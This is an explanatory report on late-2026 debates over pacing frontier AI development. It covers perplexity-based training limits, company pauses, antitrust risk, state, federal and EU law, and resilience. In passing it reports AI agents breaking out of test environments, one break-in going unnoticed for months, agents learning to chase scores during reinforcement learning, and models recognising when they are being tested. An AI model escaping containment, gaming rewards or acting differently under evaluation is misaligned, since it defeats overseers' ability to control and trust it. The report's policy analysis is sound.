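Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki thinks companies may not be testing for the next ones. He therefore wants companies to commit to a first limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI much better. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring will improve as fast.

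A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, the approach in the Sanders-Casar bill and MIRI's draft treaty. Better algorithms let companies train more capable models within the same compute limit each year, but a perplexity limit applies to the result of pretraining, however little compute it took. A member of METR's staff made this point in a comment reprinted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

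Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit, mainly that it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning after pretraining. IT之家's Chinese report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The last column gives their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

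| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A company could stay within the limit by making its model predict text slightly worse, and making a model look worse is much easier than making it look better. For instance, the company could leave the kind of text used in the test out of the training data, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning.

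Companies also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. A company that cuts the passage into 12 tokens would report a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that cuts it into 15 would report 0.8 and seem far ahead. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a shared test text.

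A limit could even make AI less safe. Kaplan warns that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July. He notes that Anthropic's automatic tests found less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. He acknowledges that this evidence is weak because models are getting better at recognising tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Progress might then jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

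In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He compared open models whose pretraining had reached the same perplexity and found that they still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, such a limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models twice as fast as before, halving would only return the company to its earlier pace.

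Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Mint's *Explained* reports that he listed weaknesses of perplexity, including that it is hard to compare across companies and misses gains made after pretraining. He proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would rely on benchmarks for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, resident evaluators, and a wait before companies use a new model to build its successor. The two scientists are closer than the argument over perplexity suggests, but combining measures leaves more room for dispute about whether a company has crossed the line.

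### What companies have held back and what they have released

Companies have begun to slow some of their work while continuing to sell new models.

| Company | Held back | Released in the same months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks; largest planned training run still on hold in September | GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited group |
| Anthropic | Moved the start of pretraining its next model from November to January; 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps build the next; general release of newer models on hold until it can better detect misuse | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

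*Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, gives the OpenAI dates. Altman and Brockman later described their September pause as costly and used it to argue for common standards, because OpenAI could not know whether its rivals were being as careful. Anthropic says no safety incident prompted its six-week delay. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

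Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in September that Amodei's essay pointed to "the right path forward". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's plan.

Some of the delays earlier in the year were involuntary. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. The government has therefore shown that it can hold back a product. But ChinaTalk doesn't count such delays as pacing, because companies can keep improving unreleased models.

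Anthropic has done the opposite since September, postponing pretraining but releasing finished models. This fits Amodei's definition of pacing. Any effect on capabilities would appear only in later models, so outsiders can't yet tell whether there will be one. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October securities filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, although Anthropic alone will decide when it ends.

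### Too weak?

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". People who think superintelligence can't be made safe would see a 90-day wait as only postponing it.

Geoffrey Irving has a different complaint, that each company could stop alone. The recent delays give this some support, since a company that can postpone a training run for six weeks can evidently act without its rivals. Amodei argues that Anthropic should stay at the frontier because its safety practices attract staff and customers there, which pushes rivals to copy them. He also says he would stop if he came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, which makes it hard to hold him to the promise.

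In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they would have much force. A company that wanted to mislead could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed little. He adds that the resident evaluators don't yet have the full access the companies promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei has given three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. A worldwide pause would remove only the first reason, so Amodei would probably still oppose it.

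### Self-serving?

Other critics think the companies want rules that protect their own position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry gaining control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, similarly argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complains that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

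*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a partisan opinion column, alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a circle tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. METR acknowledges the social ties but takes no money from the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes Amodei from the left. Karpf agrees with him that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf wants governments, not the industry, to set the pace.

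Amodei accepts part of this, writing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He says states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Companies trying to capture a regulator usually ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits.

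The details of the waiting period would matter more than his motives. If it covered only models much stronger than any rival's, it would mainly slow the leading company, which would be unlikely to request it out of self-interest. If it covered any model much stronger than the same company's last one, it would slow all companies equally and help preserve their current ranking. A startup trying to reach the frontier would then face the same wait as Anthropic, with far less money to sustain it.

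US antitrust law makes it risky for companies to settle such details among themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. Lawfare warns that a pause could be one of them if it works as a detailed agreement among competitors on when to release products. If so, the companies could not defend the pause by arguing that it made people safer.

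Each company could publish its own limit, but an informal understanding that the others would match it might still attract a lawsuit. Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support for this reason. Congress could require every company to wait the same amount of time, so that competitors wouldn't need an agreement. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the White House to respond coolly to any bill.

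## What can laws do without setting the pace?

Almost every AI safety law in force leaves companies free to build stronger models as fast as they like. These laws make companies publish safety plans and report accidents, or they forbid particular uses of AI. California and the European Union have such rules for frontier companies, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Congress had not passed any by early December 2026. The rules can expose a careless company, but most give the government little say over what companies do with a model before releasing it.

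### What each tool does

A law can turn a company's published safety plan into a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already grades companies on plans like these. But each company writes its own plan, and under SB 53 it can replace a firm commitment with a vague one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does not stop companies from weakening their pledges to pause, as four had done by the summer of 2026.

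Incident reports let a regulator see patterns across competing companies that keep their failures private. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants compulsory reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California gives companies 15 days to file most reports, and New York gives them 72 hours. California counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI's July break-in probably wouldn't have qualified under that heading. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, drops that condition. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentator who is not a lawyer reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. But a company can only report what it notices, and Anthropic didn't discover a January break-in by one of its models until August.

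FLI's 2023 letter called for outside testing, and Dario Amodei now wants the law to require it. So far it is mostly voluntary in the United States. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine early versions of their models. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted version of the result, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The audit would check compliance, so a company could pass it by following a weak plan.

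Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings were far too generous. Utah legislators are debating how to avoid the same conflict when AI companies choose and pay their auditors, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the audit industry is still independent. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that legislators first have to decide what an audit would measure.

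Whistleblower protection helps because staff often know about a problem long before any outsider. FLI's index grades companies on this protection. SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing those dangers, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be protected. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 would have let whistleblowers sue, though even a successful lawsuit may not save a career in an industry with so few employers.

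FLI, the signatories of the Pro-Human declaration and some Republicans support liability. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed making companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Hawley opposes the antitrust exemption that he says AI executives want, and doesn't want them writing the rules.

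Liability is meant to make causing harm more expensive than preventing it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 4% to 2%. It prevents $2 billion a year in expected damage, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage should buy it. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $400 million a year and isn't worth buying. Liability therefore works worst for the catastrophes that MIRI and ControlAI fear, because the damage would be more than a company could pay for. Under Hawley's recklessness standard, victims would also have to prove that the company had been more than careless.

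Limits on particular uses matter most to groups such as the AI Now Institute and Fight for the Future, which object to what employers, police and governments do with AI. Since February 2025, the EU has banned several uses, including AI that infers workers' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These rules are comparatively easy to enforce because the people affected can often complain. But nobody can list every harmful use of a general-purpose model in advance, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, before any customer had used them.

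### Europe's first case

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The company behind such a model must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test a model itself, order the company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

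The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027 over break-ins by their agents. The Commission has publicly said only that it asked for information and is studying the replies, which KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates to 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their risk assessments.

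The Act may not cover a model that a company is still testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks that come from developing the most powerful models. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing and apply only once a model gets out and affects the European market. Some lawyers think the rules cover only models already on sale.

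### What Washington has produced

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it creates no legal duties (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore decide how strict its auditor will be. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

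The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would go much further. The Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess AI companies. It could suspend or restrict a company's development work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply to individual companies in emergencies, and the bill would not otherwise slow the industry.

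In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court requirement protects companies from arbitrary officials, but a court case may take too long in an emergency. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei's November plan asked for licensed testers and broader powers to block models, though nobody outside the company can tell how much the criticism influenced it.

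| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | None required | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Full powers since August 2026 | The Commission can test models | Restrict or withdraw a model; fine up to 3% of revenue |
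| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Outside auditor, no common method | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Yearly audit, licensed assessors | Suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Anthropic promised changes | Evaluators without a licence | Block a model with a court's approval |

Existing laws rely mainly on transparency, which Amodei once recommended as a first step towards stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that starting with transparency was dangerously slow for someone who expected very powerful AI within a year or two. Amodei now wants binding rules and a waiting period. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws have come to a similar view. Their *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and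 colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. It asks the companies to negotiate limits among themselves and let outsiders verify them, but doesn't explain how they could do this without breaking antitrust law.

### Should federal law override the states?

Technology companies have tried since 2025 to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. Their best argument is that state laws can conflict. Schruers told the December panel that some require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. His group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, covering AI of every kind. It also estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the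 federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that AI would be adopted faster. Schruers's concern for small businesses hardly applies to frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Opponents of a federal override reply that states act when Congress doesn't. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen many state AI laws for three years. In response, Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called a federal override a "generational mistake" in a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

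Much of the dispute is about whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor. If Congress required companies to report incidents within ten days, a ceiling would stop New York from requiring reports within 72 hours. A floor would let New York keep that rule, but the ten-day limit would replace California's 15-day one. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is close to a ceiling in three areas, because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing it to a floor. A floor would let states keep stricter laws, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which state laws were stricter.

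President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department team to challenge them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Political pressure has sometimes worked without a court ruling. A transparency bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House told the chamber's Republican leader it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, and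 he plans to bring the bill back.

### Resilience instead of restraint

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the debate focuses too much on controlling the models. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so making the leading companies' models safer, or keeping powerful models away from dangerous people, can't be the only defence. They want a range of defences and call resilience the most neglected. The research organisation RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For a hospital, that could mean backups that an intruder can't reach and staff who can work without computers.

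The argument depends on the claim that AI's effects arrive only as fast as institutions can absorb them. In medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to test drugs faster without losing safety, while others would either expect superintelligence to remove the obstacle or treat it as fixed. They criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, but they also accept that slowing change can provide useful time.

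Institutions have often been slow to adopt AI for good reason. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view, describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Yet caution may be weakening. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is quickly becoming essential to American infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This supports the call for resilience but undermines the hope that slow adoption will leave time to build it.

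Resilience also costs money that few companies want to spend. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what to do when prevention fails. Preparing a joint response benefits every company a little, but whoever pays for it bears the full cost. If a $10 million emergency system would save each of fifty companies $1 million, it is worth $50 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $9 million. Mengesha suggests shared protocols and permanent coordinating bodies, like those in nuclear safety. Funding alone won't settle what to build. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, but more than fifty experts could not fully agree on what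 AI resilience is.

The strongest reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a power company needs three years to replace its vulnerable software, and AI that can exploit that software is four years away at the old pace. The company finishes a year early. If AI progress doubles in speed, the dangerous AI arrives in two years, a year before the company is ready. There is some evidence of such a doubling. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, though OpenAI found a much smaller speed-up in its own models. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls such short timelines an outlier.

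Unlike a slowdown, resilience helps against models that people have already downloaded. But it is little use against extinction, since nobody would be left to recover. How much someone prefers it therefore depends largely on how likely they think extinction is. Pacing and resilience work well together against cyberattacks and other disasters that societies survive, because a delay is more useful if people use it to prepare.

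### Has public concern moved governments?

Most of the laws in force predate the alarm of 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2024 legislators set the August 2026 date when the new powers would begin. That date coincidentally fell less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed its bill before the incident. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but their broader draft had been public since June. Worry about AI was already common when legislators wrote these laws and may have helped, but the events of July and September can't explain them.

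The White House accord is much more plausibly a response. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the Associated Press described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. Two weeks earlier, he had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." The pressure produced only promises that no court could enforce.

Congress responded with many bills but passed none of them into law. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. He used a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, objecting that the rule might cover even software for checking prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from Democrat Mark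 Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). By the end of the month, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

The November midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A month earlier, 35% had named AI among their most important issues. But the exit poll combined AI with data centres, so the result can't be read as a vote on AI safety.

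Campaign money is no better a guide. Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic that favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races undecided. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks and their allies put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

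The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the June primary. Leading the Future also had setbacks. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. In South Carolina, the group spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. One of its main beneficiaries, the incoming Utah congressman Ben McAdams, says he wants federal guardrails for AI, so even winning candidates may not vote as their backers hope.

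Public opposition has changed the law most directly through local votes. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which might slow some construction. In Washington, the clearest change since the election is Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. It would protect stricter state laws and add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build new models. She may advance it without Obernolte. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes, so even a united Democratic majority would need four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year.
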